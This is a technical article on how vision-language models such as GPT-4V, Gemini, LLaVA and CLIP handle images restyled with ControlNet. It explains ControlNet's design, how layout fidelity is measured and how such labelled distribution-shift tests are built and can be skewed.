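# How large vision-language models handle images restyled with ControlNet

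## Distribution shift and the models under test

A large vision-language model takes an image and some text, usually a question about the image, and answers in free text. Early examples include GPT-4V, Gemini and LLaVA, all from 2023. These models get their skill from training on very large collections of pictures and writing, and researchers have long wondered how well that skill carries over to unfamiliar kinds of pictures. One way to find out is to redraw a photograph of a known object in another style and check whether the model still names the object. ControlNet, an add-on to image-generating models, makes this practical because it keeps the layout of the original picture while the appearance changes.

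In December 2023, Han, Zhou and colleagues ran this test on GPT-4V, Gemini, LLaVA and CLIP, an older system that matches images to captions (*How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*). Newer models have since replaced all four, so the results are dated, but they are still the most direct evidence on the question.

### What counts as a shift

Most machine learning methods assume that test examples come from the same source as training examples. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the image and y is its correct label. Training examples follow a probability distribution P(x, y), and test examples follow Q(x, y). A distribution shift is any difference between P and Q.

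The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The joint distribution factors as P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x), where P(x) is the probability of an image and P(y|x) is the probability of a label given that image. A covariate shift changes P(x) but not P(y|x). For example, a model that learned to recognize dogs from photographs might be given a child's crayon drawing of one. The pixels are unlike anything in its training data, but the correct label is still "dog".

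A change of classes is another matter. If a model has learned only to tell dogs from cats and the next picture shows a giraffe, none of its labels is correct. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, call this semantic shift and define it strictly: the training labels and the test labels have no member in common. (The survey also lists label shift, where only the proportions move, as when a classifier trained on equal numbers of dogs and cats goes to work in a dogs' home.)

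Restyling is meant to produce a pure covariate shift, which it does only if the edit preserves the object. If the edit turns a kettle into a vase, P(y|x) no longer supports the label "kettle", and a model that answers "vase" is right.

A vision-language model's input x has two parts, the image and the question. *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts* (Oh, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measures how far each part shifts with a divergence D, which grows as two distributions move apart. In a visual shift, D is large for the images and close to zero for the text. A restyling test is a visual shift because the wording of the question stays the same. Oh and colleagues ran two generations of LLaVA on 27 shifted variants of a set of questions about images. Answer quality fell as the shift grew, and it fell further when images and text shifted together than when either shifted alone.

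### When nobody outside knows the training data

Oh and colleagues could choose test sets near to or far from LLaVA's training distribution because its developers used public data. Researchers cannot do the same with GPT-4V. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the training data as a mixture of publicly available and licensed material, but does not explain how the company assembled it, citing competition and safety. Without the training distribution, outsiders cannot show that a test distribution differs from it. Lin and colleagues note that most mainstream vision-language models have the same problem, because their developers keep them closed or release only the trained parameters.

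Collecting unusual pictures from the web does not get around this, since much of the training data came from the web. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed how much this overlap matters for CLIP, which was known for handling drawings and paintings well even though it was supposedly a model of photographs. They took LAION-200M, a public set of about 200 million captioned web images, and built a classifier to separate natural images from "renditions" such as sketches, paintings and clip art. At least 7.9% of the set, about 16 million images, were renditions. They then trained one CLIP model from scratch on 57 million natural images and another on a random sample of the same size.

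On natural test images the two models had nearly the same accuracy, at 36.9% and 37.6%. On renditions, the model trained without renditions reached 22.0% and the other 40.7%. So a good part of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings came from training on drawings. A test set of sketches gathered online may therefore not be a distribution shift for the model, even if it looks like one to the people who made it.

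Han and colleagues therefore created their own distribution shifts. They started with kinds of images on which GPT-4V already scored well, taking the high scores as a sign that similar images were in its training data, and then altered the images in two ways, with random noise and with ControlNet. This reasoning is sensible but indirect. A model that generalises can also score well on kinds of images it was not trained on, so a high score alone does not show what the training data contained.

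Gaussian noise adds a random value to every pixel, but the picture still shows the same steel kettle in the same kitchen. Restyling replaces the surfaces, colours and lighting, and sometimes the surroundings, yet the result still looks like an ordinary picture. Noise tests how well a model tolerates a poor signal, while restyling comes closer to testing whether the model's recognition of a kettle depends on how kettles usually look in photographs.

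Noisy images are also less clearly a distribution shift than ControlNet images. Han and colleagues describe both as entirely novel to GPT-4V, which is hard to accept for the noisy ones. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched the LAION web collection for the corruptions used in ImageNet-C, a standard robustness test, and readily found real examples of the same noise, blur and compression damage. Their replacement for ImageNet-C uses deliberately odd distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. The Fréchet inception distance from LAION, which measures how far apart two image collections lie in a model's internal features, was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their distortions.

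ControlNet images fall somewhere between familiar and unfamiliar data. A picture generated after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data, but it lacks the artificial look of a mosaic, and its style may still be familiar. For example, a dog repainted in watercolour is a new image, but web collections contain many watercolours.

### How the four systems work

CLIP is the simplest of the four models, and the way it works is the most relevant to the other three. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million images paired with text, as described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. Its image encoder and text encoder each turn their input into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training adjusts both encoders on large batches of image-text pairs so that the vectors of true pairs point in similar directions and those of mismatched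 pairs do not.

To use CLIP as a classifier, a researcher writes one caption per class, for instance "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a horse.", and encodes them all. For an image x, let s_k be the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the vector of caption k. CLIP's probability for class k is then

p(k | x) = exp(s_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / τ)

where the sum runs over all the captions and τ, the temperature, is a constant from training that controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best match. The class with the highest probability is the answer. CLIP writes no text of its own, so it always returns an item from the list.

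Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification, in which the model gets no training on the task and no worked examples. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes, without using any of its 1.28 million labelled training images. Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" for unseen datasets, a broader sense than the usual one in computer vision, which was unseen categories. The objects themselves can be familiar, since CLIP's training images included many dogs, for example. Han and colleagues tested all four models zero-shot in the broader sense.

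LLaVA adds a language model. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes the common design of vision-language models as a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them, and LLaVA is about as plain an instance as one could build. In the original version, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the encoder comes from CLIP and the language model is Vicuna, an open chatbot. CLIP's encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors Z. A matrix W converts these into vectors of the size that Vicuna uses for words:

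H = W · Z

Vicuna then receives H together with the words of the question and generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Liu and colleagues trained the model in two stages. They first adjusted only W, on 595,000 captioned images, to make the image vectors usable by the language model. They then trained W and Vicuna together on 158,000 examples of conversations, descriptions and reasoning about images. CLIP's encoder stayed frozen throughout, so Vicuna could use only the features CLIP already extracted.

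Han and colleagues tested the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). It replaces the original LLaVA's single matrix with a small two-layer network and uses a version of the same CLIP encoder that takes higher-resolution images, 336 pixels on a side. Han and colleagues used a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/16, as their baseline. A gap between LLaVA and CLIP could therefore come from the language model or from LLaVA's better encoder.

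Much less is public about the other two models, GPT-4V and Gemini. OpenAI discloses that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard neural network design for language, trained to predict the next token and then refined with human feedback. The company gives no further details of the architecture, so outsiders cannot tell how GPT-4V processes an image. Google's report, *Gemini* (2023), gives slightly more detail, but only in outline. Gemini also builds on the Transformer, and its image handling draws on three earlier Google systems (Flamingo, CoCa and PaLI). It was trained on a mix of images and text from the start, whereas LLaVA joins two parts that were already trained. Han and colleagues used both models through their makers' online services, under the names gpt-4-vision-preview and gemini-pro-vision, and could observe only the answers.

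### Classification as a multiple-choice question

Han and colleagues had the models choose from a list of classes, which avoided having to decide whether a free-text answer such as "a brown mare in a field" counts as correct for a picture of a horse. Their prompt asks "What is in this image?", names every class in the dataset, and requests one choice from the list, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the reasoning behind the answer, all in a fixed format.

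This design affects the scores. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, compared three formats on ImageNet: no list of answers, a short list containing the right answer and a few wrong ones, and the full list of classes. Short lists inflated accuracy, but accuracy fell by 10 to 15% when Kisel and colleagues replaced random wrong answers with ones that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right answer. Han and colleagues' prompt looks like a short multiple-choice question but lists every class, so it is short only when the dataset has few classes.

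A problem with long lists is that a model may give a name that is not on the list. If the options include "kettle" and the model answers "teapot", the experimenter can mark the answer wrong, discard it or map it to the closest option. Kisel and colleagues tried this mapping on answers to the 1,000-class question. It raised the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a later relative of LLaVA, from 43.4% to 52.7%, but that of GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4V, only from 75.4% to 76.4%. Marking such answers wrong can therefore lower one model's score far more than another's for reasons that have little to do with vision.

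### The three source datasets

Han and colleagues took the images for their altered sets from three existing datasets, each divided into four "domains". PACS spans four artistic media and seven classes (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person). VLCS combines four photo collections that differ in image quality, lighting and background. Office-Home covers everyday objects in four visual categories, from artwork to product pictures.

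| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Accuracy from pure guessing | Expected lucky hits in 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | art painting, cartoon, photo, sketch | 7 | 14.3% | 257 |
| VLCS | four photo collections | 5 | 20.0% | 360 |
| Office-Home | art, clipart, product, real world | 65 | 1.5% | 28 |

With k equally likely options, a blind guess is right with probability 1/k, so having fewer options also raises the score of a model that recognises only some of the images. A model that recognises half the images and guesses at the rest would score 60% on VLCS, which has five options (50% plus a fifth of the remaining 50%). It would score 50.8% on Office-Home, which has 65.

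A long list of classes also makes it harder to answer by elimination. An unclear shape with four legs and a long neck is almost certainly a giraffe if the alternatives are a guitar and a house, whereas Office-Home has separate classes for pen, pencil and marker. However, accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of classes. On 1,800 unaltered images from each dataset, CLIP's accuracy was 96.1% on PACS, 80.8% on VLCS, which has fewer classes than PACS, and 77.8% on Office-Home.

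## How ControlNet changes appearance and keeps layout

ControlNet works only when attached to a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. The diffusion model supplies colours, textures and lighting, while ControlNet steers it to keep outlines, distances or limb positions roughly as they were in the source image.

### Generating an image from noise

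*Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced ControlNet as an add-on to the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion is a large-scale version of a design from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021).

Earlier diffusion models worked directly on pixels and were slow. Producing 50,000 images took about five days on one A100 graphics processor, and much of that computation went into details too fine to notice. Rombach and colleagues therefore trained an autoencoder first. Its encoder compresses an image into a small grid of numbers called a latent, and its decoder turns a latent back into an image. In Stable Diffusion, a colour image of 512×512 pixels becomes a 64×64 latent with four numbers at each position, so the generator handles 16,384 numbers instead of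 786,432.

Training then works on the latents. For a training image with latent z_0, the procedure picks a time step t at random and mixes in Gaussian noise ε:

z_t = √ᾱ_t · z_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The constant ᾱ_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as t grows, so z_t is almost clean at small t and almost pure noise at large t. A network ε_θ receives the noisy latent, the time step and the encoded text prompt τ(y), and tries to predict the noise. The training loss is its average squared error:

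L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖² ]

A network that predicts noise well can also generate images. It starts from a latent of pure noise, predicts the noise in it, removes part of that noise, and repeats, often for 20 to 50 steps. The decoder then turns the final latent into an image. The prompt influences the predictions through cross-attention layers, where each position in the latent draws on the words most relevant to it.

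### A locked network and a trainable copy

A prompt gives little control over layout. "A kettle on a stove" leaves the kettle's shape and position open, and describing a particular kettle's exact outline in words is nearly impossible. Further training the generator on pairs of edge maps and photographs could add this control, but the largest datasets for tasks of this kind hold about 100,000 images, 50,000 times fewer than LAION-5B, the web collection used to train Stable Diffusion. Training on so little data can make the generator overfit and lose abilities it already has.

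Zhang and colleagues avoided this by locking all of the generator's parameters. The generator's denoising network is a U-Net with 12 encoder blocks that shrink the latent from 64×64 to 8×8, a middle block, and 12 decoder blocks that restore the size. Skip connections carry the encoder's outputs to the decoder. ControlNet is a trainable copy of the encoder blocks and the middle block. It also receives the conditioning image, and it adds its outputs to the locked network's skip connections and middle block.

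For a single block, let x be the input features, F the block's computation and Θ its locked parameters. The block alone would output F(x; Θ). With ControlNet the output is

y = F(x; Θ) + Z(F(x + Z(c; Θz1); Θc); Θz2)

Here c stands for features that a small four-layer network extracts from the conditioning image, and Θc for the parameters of the trainable copy. Z is a 1×1 convolution, which multiplies the feature vector at each position by a weight matrix W and adds a bias B. The input convolution, with parameters Θz1, processes c before it enters the copy. The output convolution, with parameters Θz2, processes the copy's result before it enters the locked network.

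Before training, W and B are zero in both convolutions, so the input convolution adds nothing to x and the output convolution returns zero whatever the copy computes. The result is y = F(x; Θ), the same as before ControlNet was attached. Random starting weights would feed noise into a working network. When Zhang and colleagues tried them, performance fell to about the level of a much smaller add-on that had no copy of the encoder.

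It may seem that a layer full of zeros could never learn. The gradients show why it can. For a convolution Z = W·I + B with input I,

∂Z/∂W = I,  ∂Z/∂B = 1,  ∂Z/∂I = W = 0

The weights change at the first training step because their gradient depends on the input, which is not zero. Suppose a weight starts at 0, its input is 2, the loss gradient at its output is 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1. The new weight is 0 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 2 = −0.1.

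At the first training step, only the output convolution changes, because its zero weights block the error signal from reaching anything further back. After that step the weights are no longer zero, so the whole add-on, including the copy and the input convolution, learns from the second step onward.

The training loss is the same noise-prediction error as before, with the conditioning image as an extra input. Each training example consists of a photograph, its caption and a map that a detector extracted from the photograph. No term in the loss compares the layout of a generated picture with the map. ControlNet learns to follow the map only because the map helps it predict the noise. Zhang and colleagues also replaced half of the captions with empty text, so that ControlNet would learn to recognise content from the map alone. ControlNet starts to follow the map abruptly, usually within 10,000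 training steps and at step 6,133 in one of their runs.

Because training a ControlNet leaves the generator unchanged, the same ControlNet also works with variants of Stable Diffusion that other people have retrained, such as one for comic-book art. A researcher can therefore change the style by swapping the generator as well as by changing the prompt. Hugging Face's *ControlNet*, a guide to the Diffusers software library, also covers ControlNets for newer generators, including Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.

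### What each conditioning image keeps

In the standard set-up, generation starts from pure noise, and only the conditioning image carries information from the original photograph. (Image-to-image generation instead starts from a noised version of the photograph, so colours and shading can carry over.) The generator has to fill in whatever the detector leaves out, so the type of map limits how much of the original object can be preserved.

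| Conditioning image | What it looks like | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canny edges | thin white lines on black | outlines, inner contours, sharp markings | colour, material, faint boundaries |
| Soft edges | lines of varying strength | outlines and how pronounced they are | colour, most fine texture |
| Depth | a greyscale map of distance | three-dimensional shape and arrangement | colour, flat markings such as a printed logo |
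| Segmentation | one flat colour per region | the outline and category of each region | everything inside a region |
| Pose | a stick figure of joints and limbs | body position | clothing, face, body outline, all objects |

Pose maps are useless for most object tests because the detectors look for human joints. Zhang and colleagues included an image in the pose training set only if at least 30% of a person's key points were visible. Of the seven PACS classes, only "person" would produce a usable map. Segmentation maps use colours to represent categories on a fixed list, so the identity of any object not on the list is lost before generation begins.

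According to Hugging Face's *Controlnet*, the model card for the soft-edge version, the usual soft-edge detectors tend to hide a degraded greyscale copy of the photograph inside the edge map. The first soft-edge ControlNet learned to restore this copy, so for version 1.1 the developers filtered 75% of the training maps to remove it. A test built with the older version may therefore involve a smaller shift than one would expect from its edge maps, because the model could restore some of the original shading.

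The same model card lists 14 ControlNets for Stable Diffusion 1.5, including ones for straight lines, scribbles and surface orientation. Conditioning images can also be plain black-and-white shapes, so one object's shape can be built into a picture of something else.

### Prompt, guidance, strength and seed

The prompt sets the style and usually the object. Zhang and colleagues compared four prompt settings. In one example, a scribble of a house, they used no prompt, a prompt that left out the object ("high-quality and detailed masterpiece"), a conflicting prompt ("delicious cake") and a prompt that named the house. A prompt for a restyling test would normally name both the object and the new style.

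The guidance scale controls how hard the generator pushes towards the prompt. At every step the network makes one noise prediction without the prompt, ε_uc, and one with it, ε_c. It then combines them as

ε = ε_uc + β · (ε_c − ε_uc)

where β is the guidance scale. If the predictions for one number in the latent are 0.20 and 0.25, a scale of 1 gives 0.25 and a scale of 7 gives 0.55. Zhang and colleagues used 7 by default, so they exaggerated the prompt's effect considerably, which is normal for Stable Diffusion. High guidance tends to produce a more emphatic watercolour, and a more typical kettle if the prompt names one.

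The effect of guidance also depends on which predictions receive the conditioning image. If both receive it and there is no prompt, the predictions are identical and guidance has no effect. If only ε_c receives it, guidance amplifies the conditioning image too strongly. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding the image only to ε_c and weighting each connection by 64/h, where h is the size of the block, which gives coarse blocks up to eight times the weight of fine ones.

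Conditioning strength is a multiplier α on the features h_cond that ControlNet adds to the locked network's features h, giving h + α · h_cond. *SmartControl* (2024) varied α between 1 and 0 for prompts that did not match the map. The generator forced the prompted object into the map's shape at 1, and the map had no effect at 0. Some pairs of prompt and map had a good value in between, but it differed from pair to pair. *SemanticControl* (2025) found that when the prompt and map describe entirely different subjects, there may be no value that produces a convincing image.

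Raising α does not guarantee a more faithful layout. When Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) raised it in *ControlNet++*, control did not improve, and the images were sometimes severely distorted. Timing also matters. When Zhang and colleagues switched ControlNet off for the last half of the denoising steps, the results no longer followed the input shape.

The random seed fixes the initial noise. With the same map, prompt and settings, a new seed gives a different picture, perhaps with a copper kettle instead of a blue one, or with an extra cup beside it. Recording the seed makes an image reproducible but does not remove this variation. Li and colleagues therefore generated four sets of images for each measurement and averaged the results. A restyling test with one image per photograph cannot separate the effect of the style from the effect of the seed on any single item, although the seed effects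 average out to some extent over hundreds of items.

### A kettle, from photograph to watercolour

Suppose a photograph of 512×512 pixels shows a steel kettle on a gas stove in front of a tiled wall.

A Canny detector measures how sharply brightness changes at each pixel. With the thresholds in the Hugging Face guide, 100 and 200, it keeps every edge pixel above 200, drops everything below 100, and keeps pixels in between only where they connect to a stronger edge. The resulting map shows the kettle's body, spout, handle and lid as white lines, along with the grid of tiles, the burner and a few curves inside the kettle where the steel reflects a window. The detector can't mark those curves as reflections, so they look the same as real contours.

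ControlNet's small input network turns the map into a 64×64 grid of features. The researcher writes the prompt "a watercolour painting of a kettle on a stove" and chooses 20 steps, a guidance scale of 7, a conditioning strength of 1 and a seed. The seed determines a 64×64 latent of pure noise.

At each step, the locked encoder processes the noisy latent and the prompt, while the trainable copy processes both of these and the map. The locked decoder predicts the noise from the sum of their outputs. Early steps determine the broad layout, and later steps fill in the detail. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the finished latent into an image.

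If all goes well, the result is a watercolour kettle with the same outline, spout and handle, but without the steel or the photographic lighting. The tiles are probably still there, though they may have become patterned wallpaper. The reflected window is harder to predict, because the generator has to fit something to its lines and could turn them into a painted decoration on the kettle's side. The new image keeps the label "kettle" from the original photograph, on the assumption that it still fits.

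### How the object can disappear

An object's shape can be lost in the edge map, before the generator runs. A white kettle in front of a white wall has little contrast, so parts of its outline may fall below the lower threshold. If the spout and handle are missing, the map shows a rounded blob, and the generator could paint a vase that fits it. Lowering the thresholds recovers faint outlines but also picks up more shadows and wood grain.

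The generator can misinterpret even a complete map. Zhang and colleagues show one edge map from which their model produced what looks like an aerial view of farmland. Adding the prompt "a glass of water" did not correct the mistake. Naming the object helps, but even a strong prompt cannot always fix how the model interprets the lines.

Leaving the object out of the prompt is riskier, but the evidence on how much riskier is mixed. ControlNet can often infer the content from the map because some of its training captions were empty, and Zhang and colleagues report that it succeeded on a sketch of a house in all four prompt settings. Li and colleagues found that it often struggled when the prompt was empty or contradicted a segmentation map. Both findings rest on a few displayed examples, with different types of map. A house is also easy to recognise from its shape. A kettle has nearly the same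 outline as a teapot, so if the prompt only asks for "a watercolour painting", the generator may draw either.

The remaining risk is that restyling adds objects, because areas with no edges place little restriction on what appears there. Li and colleagues saw earlier methods add picture frames to bare walls in images made from segmentation maps. An extra object matters if it belongs to another class on the answer list. For example, if a pencil appears beside the pen in an Office-Home image, "pencil" becomes a defensible answer.

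Generators can also add new material to the object itself. *Salient Object-Aware Background Generation using Text-Guided Diffusion Models* (Eshratifar, Soares et al., 2024) studied generators that paint a new background around an existing object. They often extended the object beyond its original boundary, in one case turning a bench into a bed. Adding a ControlNet conditioned on the object's mask reduced this expansion by a factor of 3.6 on average compared with the same generator without it. Conditioning can therefore do a lot to protect an object's identity, but some expansion remains.

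### Measuring how much layout survives

The usual way to measure layout fidelity is to run the detector again. A researcher extracts a new map from the generated image and compares it with the map that ControlNet received. The comparison depends on the type of map:

- For Canny edges it is the F1 score. Precision P is the share of edge pixels in the new image that were also in the original map, recall R is the share of the original edge pixels that reappear, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). Published scores multiply this by 100.
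- For segmentation it is intersection over union (IoU), the area where two regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, averaged over classes as mIoU.
- For depth it is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), where lower is better.
- For soft edges it is structural similarity (SSIM), which reaches 1 for identical images.

Zhang and colleagues applied this to images made from segmentation maps and obtained an IoU of 0.35. The same segmentation model reached only 0.58 on the real photographs, so part of the gap to a perfect score comes from the segmentation model's errors. Such models can also fail specifically on generated images. Eshratifar and colleagues had to abandon the models they first used to outline objects, which performed extremely poorly on generated images, probably because of distribution shift.

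The edge score is especially strict. If a line moves two pixels to the left, it counts as a missing edge in the old position and a false one in the new. Brush texture also lowers the score. If a map has 10,000 edge pixels and a watercolour has 20,000, of which 5,000 coincide, precision is 25%, recall is 50% and F1 is about 33, even if anyone would recognise the kettle at once.

ControlNet's actual Canny score is close to that, at 34.65 on 5,000 test images. Li and colleagues argue that the cause lies in training, which rewards correct noise prediction and only indirectly rewards a correct layout. Their ControlNet++ adds a second loss. During training, a detector extracts a map from the generated image, and the loss measures the difference between that map and the input:

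L_total = L_train + λ · L_reward

where L_train is the ordinary diffusion loss, L_reward is the difference between the maps and λ sets its weight. Computing L_reward on fully generated images would be very expensive, since by their estimate 50 denoising steps would need about 340 gigabytes of graphics memory for one image. They instead add a small amount of noise to a training photograph, remove it in a single step and compare maps at that point.

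The new loss raised the Canny score modestly, to 37.04. SSIM for soft edges rose from 0.76 to 0.81, and mIoU for segmentation rose from 32.55 to 43.64. In a study with 20 people, ControlNet++ received 76.8% of the votes for best match to a segmentation map, against 16.7% for ControlNet. The segmentation gain is more convincing than the edge gains because Li and colleagues scored segmentation with a different, stronger model than the one in the loss. For edges, they used the same detector in the loss and the scoring, so some of the improvement may reflect fitting to that detector.

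Weak layout control can make generated images less useful as training data when they keep the labels of their source images. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues paired generated images with the original human-made segmentation labels and added them to the training data for another segmentation model. Images from ControlNet made almost no difference, with the model scoring 34.08 mIoU without them and 34.11 with them. Images from ControlNet++ added 1.76 points. Segmentation labels assign a category to every pixel, so small displacements that would not affect a single label such as "kettle" make them less accurate.

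A generator that makes better-looking images does not automatically keep layout better. In the same comparison, a ControlNet for the newer SDXL generator had a depth error of 40.00, compared with 35.90 for the one built on Stable Diffusion 1.5, though the SDXL version was not an official release.

### General image editors

By 2026, a researcher could get a watercolour kettle from a general image editor without using ControlNet. In *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how well such editors follow conditioning images without being trained to do so. They gave Qwen-Image-Edit, which builds on a 20-billion-parameter model, the conditioning map as an ordinary picture, along with a caption and an instruction to produce a matching photograph. The table compares its results with those of the specialised tools.

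| Conditioning image | Measure | ControlNet | ControlNet++ | Qwen-Image-Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canny edges | F1, higher is better | 34.65 | 37.04 | 14.90 |
| Depth | RMSE, lower is better | 35.90 | 28.32 | 33.83 |
| Segmentation (ADE20K) | mIoU, higher is better | 32.55 | 43.64 | 46.24 |
| Pose | pose similarity, higher is better | 69.19 | – | 65.97 |

The editor did far worse than ControlNet on Canny edges. Given only the caption, it scored 6.75, roughly the overlap to expect between two pictures of the same subject. Adding the edge map raised its score by about 8 points, while ControlNet scored about 28 points above the caption-only result. Replacing the map with a written description gave only 7.79, so the editor did get spatial information from the map that the description didn't provide.

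The other results are much closer, and on segmentation the editor beats both specialised tools. That lead is partly due to the set-up. Yang and colleagues wrote new, richer captions for the segmentation test after noticing that prompt quality strongly affected how well the editors followed the map, while the ControlNet figures come from the earlier paper. Still, it makes sense overall that general editors can follow large regions and coarse depth but have trouble keeping thin lines in exactly the right place.

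The score of 14.90 does not measure how well an editor preserves layout when asked to turn a photograph into a watercolour. The editor then works from the whole photograph, including its colour and texture, so it may well keep the outlines better. It may also keep more of the original appearance, which would make the shift smaller.

The score does rule out replacing ControlNet with a general editor in an edge-based test and assuming the new images are equivalent. If a vision-language model then did worse, the cause could be the new style or outlines that had moved, and accuracy alone would not distinguish them. Anyone building such a test should measure layout fidelity on the actual images, with the same detector and thresholds for every tool. In these results, a purpose-trained ControlNet was still the better choice for an experiment that depends on exact contours.

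A high layout fidelity score does not guarantee that the label is still right. The farmland picture could have followed its edge map closely and still shown the wrong thing, and a loosely painted kettle with an F1 of 15 may still be easy to recognise. Label retention therefore needs a separate check, in which a person or a model has to identify the object in the finished picture.

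## Building a labelled test from edited images

A restyled picture of a kettle becomes a test item once it has a label, a question and a rule for marking the answer. The construction takes seven steps:

1. Choose n source images x_i with known labels y_i from a fixed list of classes.
2. Edit each image to get x′_i, recording the conditioning image, prompt, settings and seed.
3. Carry the label over, so that x′_i also has the label y_i.
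4. Check that the object is still recognisable in x′_i, and drop the pair if it is not.
5. Put the same question to the model about x_i and about x′_i.
6. Score each answer as 1 if it matches y_i and 0 if it does not. This gives s_i for the original and s′_i for the edited image.
7. Compare the scores. The estimated effect of the edit is the average drop, D = (1/n) Σ (s_i − s′_i).

### Where the steps can fail

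Problems can start with the source images. A photograph labelled "kettle" may also show another object from the list. Keeping only photographs that the model has already named correctly is also risky, because accuracy can then fall on a second run without any editing. Suppose a model always recognises 800 of 1,000 photographs and answers the other 200 correctly half the time. About 900 photographs pass this screen. On a second run, the model gets about 850 of those 900 right, or 94%, a drop of almost 6 points from 100%.

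Editing can remove the labelled object or add another. It also lets the researcher choose among images generated from different seeds. If the object is a kettle, picking the best-looking image by eye probably favours typical kettles, which makes the test easier, so it is better to fix the selection rule in advance.

An edited image can keep the original's label without new annotation, but the label can be trusted only if the check that follows is sound. "Is there a kettle in this picture?" is a more lenient check than "What is this?", because people know to look for a kettle. A picture that passes only the lenient check is harder than it seems, because the model being tested has to come up with the name itself or pick it from a long list.

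The order of the options can affect a model's answer. For *CompoSET*, a benchmark of image pairs that differ by one edit, Delisle and Perona (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash which of two images matched a caption. The model chose correctly 76.5% of the time when the right image came first and 30.0% when it came second. They therefore asked every question twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results.

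The rule for unusable answers can also change the result. *SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an automated pipeline for building tests of this kind, counts an answer as wrong if its software cannot parse it. Other researchers leave non-responses out. If a model answers 720 of 1,000 questions correctly and gives no usable answer to 100, its accuracy is 72% under the first rule and 80% under the second. A model that refuses more often on restyled images than on photographs could therefore show a drop in accuracy under the first rule but not the second.

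The final comparison covers everything that changed between the two images. A watercolour made with ControlNet differs from its source photograph in style, but it is also a generated image and may have a slightly different background. D alone cannot separate the effects of these differences.

### How lost objects lower the score

Suppose the researcher skips the label check. Let r be the share of edits that keep the object, a the model's accuracy on those, and g its accuracy on the rest, where the carried-over label is wrong. Then

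measured accuracy = r · a + (1 − r) · g

With r = 0.90, a = 0.85 and g = 0.05, the score is 0.765 + 0.005 = 0.77, or 77%. If the model also scored 85% on the original photographs, it would seem to have lost 8 points, even though its accuracy on the valid images had not changed.

The formula also works in reverse. If a researcher knows r and can estimate g, then

a = (measured accuracy − (1 − r) · g) / r

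In practice, r is estimated from a sample. If people check 200 edited images and find the object in 180, the estimate is 90%, plus or minus about 4 points. A measured score of 77% could then correspond to a true accuracy anywhere from 81% to 89%, and sampling error in the score itself widens that range. Removing the bad images is safer than correcting the score for them, but it requires checking every image.

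The value of g depends on the model and on what the image now shows. If a kettle has turned into a vase and "vase" is on the list, a good model will answer "vase" and g will be close to zero. A model that guesses "kettle" because there is a stove in the image will have a higher g. Unchecked labels can therefore inflate the weaker model's score. With r = 0.90, raising g from 0.05 to 0.50 adds 4.5 points.

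Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues measured how r falls as edits get stronger in *CNS-Bench* (2025). They generated images of 100 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion and used small trained adapters, not ControlNet, to add snow or a cartoon style in adjustable amounts. They discarded the images that failed automatic checks even without the edit, which left 2,966 at each strength. Automatic classifiers passed the easy ones, and two people judged each of the rest. The last column below applies the formula to an imaginary model with a = 0.85 and g = 0.05.

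| Edit strength | Images that kept the object | r | Score of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,955 | 99.6% | 84.7% |
| 1.0 | 2,906 | 98.0% | 83.4% |
| 1.5 | 2,740 | 92.4% | 78.9% |
| 2.0 | 2,498 | 84.2% | 72.4% |
| 2.5 | 2,110 | 71.1% | 61.9% |

The imaginary model has no weakness, yet its scores fall as if it were getting steadily worse under increasing distribution shift. Real models may also get worse, but an unchecked test would mix a real decline with this apparent one, especially at the strong edits that researchers most want to study.

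Without a check for images that have lost their object, a test exaggerates the drop in accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues tried a common way to automate this check, which drops an image when CLIP gives it a low score for matching its class name. It caught 90% of the images that had lost their object, but it also removed 36% of the valid ones. The valid images it removed were mostly hard ones, so a standard classifier's accuracy fell less on the filtered set than on the hand-labelled set.

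Dünkel and colleagues built a better filter by combining CLIP with DINOv2, a model trained on images alone. They compared each edited image with both its unedited version and the class name. The filter removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. When people inspected 300 images from the finished benchmark, they found three that no longer showed the class.

Filtering with CLIP is especially problematic when CLIP is one of the models under test, or supplies the image encoder for one, as it does for LLaVA, because the filter then removes images on which that model would probably have failed. Larger vision-language models are not an obvious replacement, because *EditInspector* (2025), a benchmark for judging text-guided edits, found that leading models assessed such edits poorly.

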